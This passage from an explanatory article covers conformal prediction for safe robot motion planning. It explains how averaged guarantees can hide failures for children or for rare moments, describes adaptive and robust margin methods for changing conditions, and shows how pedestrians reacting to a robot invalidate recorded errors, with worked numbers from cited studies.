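Training the policy with a fixed penalty for unfit routes made up much of the difference, but the best penalty depended on the limit. When the limit changed, the planner that predicted outcomes needed only a new margin.

The bound applies to choosing a route, and Iqbal and Kumar say it doesn't limit falls or failed missions. A robot that always took routes with a 70% chance of success would have a loss of zero and fail on 30% of its missions. The limit also applies to the error rate across all missions, including those the robot declines. At the 5% limit, the humanoid chose wrongly on 4.1% of all missions, but on 6.4% of those it accepted.

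The 0.7 level is also less precise than it looks, because the simulation ran each stretch of ground only twice under each set of conditions. A route therefore counted as fit exactly when both runs succeeded on every stretch. A stretch with a true success rate of 50% would pass that test one time in four. The routes combined separately recorded stretches, and no robot walked a whole route.

### An average that hides a dangerous case

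A conformal guarantee can hold overall and still fail badly for some people. Suppose 95% of the people the courier meets are adults and 5% are children, who change direction more suddenly. If the circle misses 7% of the adults and 67% of the children, it misses 10% of people overall, which the guarantee allows.

The designer could calibrate the margin separately for children, and the guarantee would then hold for them as a group. But a guarantee of 1 in 10,000 would need 9,999 recordings of children, and because children make up only 5% of encounters, the courier would take more than five years to collect them. The software would also have to recognise a child reliably before choosing the margin.

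The margin can also vary with the surroundings. In *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to set the margin at each point of a path from features such as the width of the passage, then corrected its output with one conformal offset. In simulated buildings with faulty sensing, the robot reached its goal in 91.5% of trials, compared with 87.8% for a fixed margin. Its paths were 4.5% longer than those of a planner with no margin, compared with 12.2% longer for the fixed margin.

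The varying margin is wider where the network predicts larger errors, which probably helps in many cases where errors are worse than average. But the formal guarantee still holds only on average, so it does not protect the robot when the network underestimates its error.

### When conditions change

If a clinic opens behind the door and the corridor fills with hurried visitors, the old errors are no longer exchangeable with the new ones. One response is to keep adjusting the margin. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, update the miss rate that goes into the rank formula after every step:

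δ<sub>t+1</sub> = δ<sub>t</sub> + γ(δ − e<sub>t</sub>)

Here e<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the last circle missed and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets how fast δ<sub>t</sub> adjusts. With a target of 10% and a γ of 0.05, each miss lowers δ<sub>t</sub> by 0.045, which enlarges the circle, and each hit raises δ<sub>t</sub> by 0.005.

However people move, if δ<sub>t</sub> starts at the target, the average coverage over *T* steps is at least 90% minus 3/*T*, which is 89% for 300 steps. The proof covers only predictions one step ahead. For longer predictions, the planner has to wait to see how earlier ones turned out, and Dixit and colleagues treat the bound as a good approximation.

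An average over time can hide danger just as an average over people can. A circle that was right for 270 uneventful steps and wrong for all 30 steps in which somebody walked in front of the courier would have a coverage of 90%. The rule also works poorly when the target miss rate is very low. With a target of 1 in 10,000 and the same γ, a single miss pushes δ<sub>t</sub> below zero, which makes the circle infinitely large for about 10,000 steps. At ten steps a second, the courier would stand still for about 17 minutes. A smaller γ avoids this but makes the circle adapt more slowly. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the adaptive regions as a shield that restricts which actions a POMDP planner may choose.

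Robust conformal prediction instead enlarges the margin in advance. If the change in conditions makes no error grow by more than *r*, adding *r* to the margin preserves the guarantee at every step, not just on average over time. Knowing *r* is difficult, so Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, estimate it from some data collected under the new conditions or similar ones. To keep *r* small, they also train a generative model to produce artificial errors that match something the robot can observe, such as how fast others are moving sideways.

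They tested this with a simulated vehicle and two moving obstacles in ten settings that differed increasingly from the original. With a target of 90%, the robust versions kept coverage at the target in all ten and avoided nearly all collisions. When the vehicle planned only once, margins from the original data led to frequent collisions. Replanning prevented many of these even where coverage had fallen. The shifts were smooth changes in speed and direction, and the generative model had trained on every second setting, so the unseen ones were close to settings in its training data. A new kind of hazard, such as children on scooters, would be a harder test.

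A robot can also stop when conditions look unfamiliar. Iqbal and Kumar tested a planner with such a check on 80 robots with worse damage than any in the training data. The planner still chose wrongly on only 3.5% of missions, but it declined 47% of them, and the guarantee no longer applied.

### When people react to the robot

Lindemann and colleagues assume that the robot's movements don't affect what pedestrians do. If they do, changing the margin changes the robot's path, which changes how people behave, so the recorded errors are out of date. For example, while the courier keeps 2 m away, people walk straight on and the predictor is accurate. The designer sees the small errors and shrinks the margin. The courier then passes much closer, people step aside, and the predictions are wrong.

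Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, shrink the margin in stages. They start with a radius large enough to be safe, run the robot many times, and compute the new ranked error *q*. The next radius has to cover *q* plus the most that people's behaviour could change because of the robot's new path. If that change is at most κ times the change in the radius, and *q* is smaller than the old radius, the smallest safe choice is

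r<sub>new</sub> = (q + κ · r<sub>old</sub>) / (1 + κ)

If the old radius is 2 m, *q* is 0.8 m and κ is 0.5, the new radius is 1.2 m. The radius has shrunk by 0.8 m, and it now exceeds *q* by half that amount, 0.4 m.

In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, this method kept coverage at the 90% target throughout. When the researchers recalibrated without the extra allowance, coverage fell to near zero in the early rounds and recovered only after the radius settled. Coverage also fell to near zero when they calibrated the margin once and never updated it. A pedestrian who leaves the circle is not necessarily hit, especially when moving away from the car. In a second test, with drones trained to avoid each other, no collisions occurred under any method, and the staged method reduced the radius from 8 m to about 1 m in five rounds.

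The guarantee holds only if κ is below 1 and the first radius is safe. Somebody has to estimate how strongly people react, and a few who react much more strongly than the rest could break the bound. The method also needs a new batch of runs for every update. In the car test, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues used 1,000 runs per round for a 10% miss rate with 95% confidence. For a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, their formula would require about 150 million runs. A calculation designed for rare misses would reduce that to about 30,000, but the courier would still need 300 days for each round.
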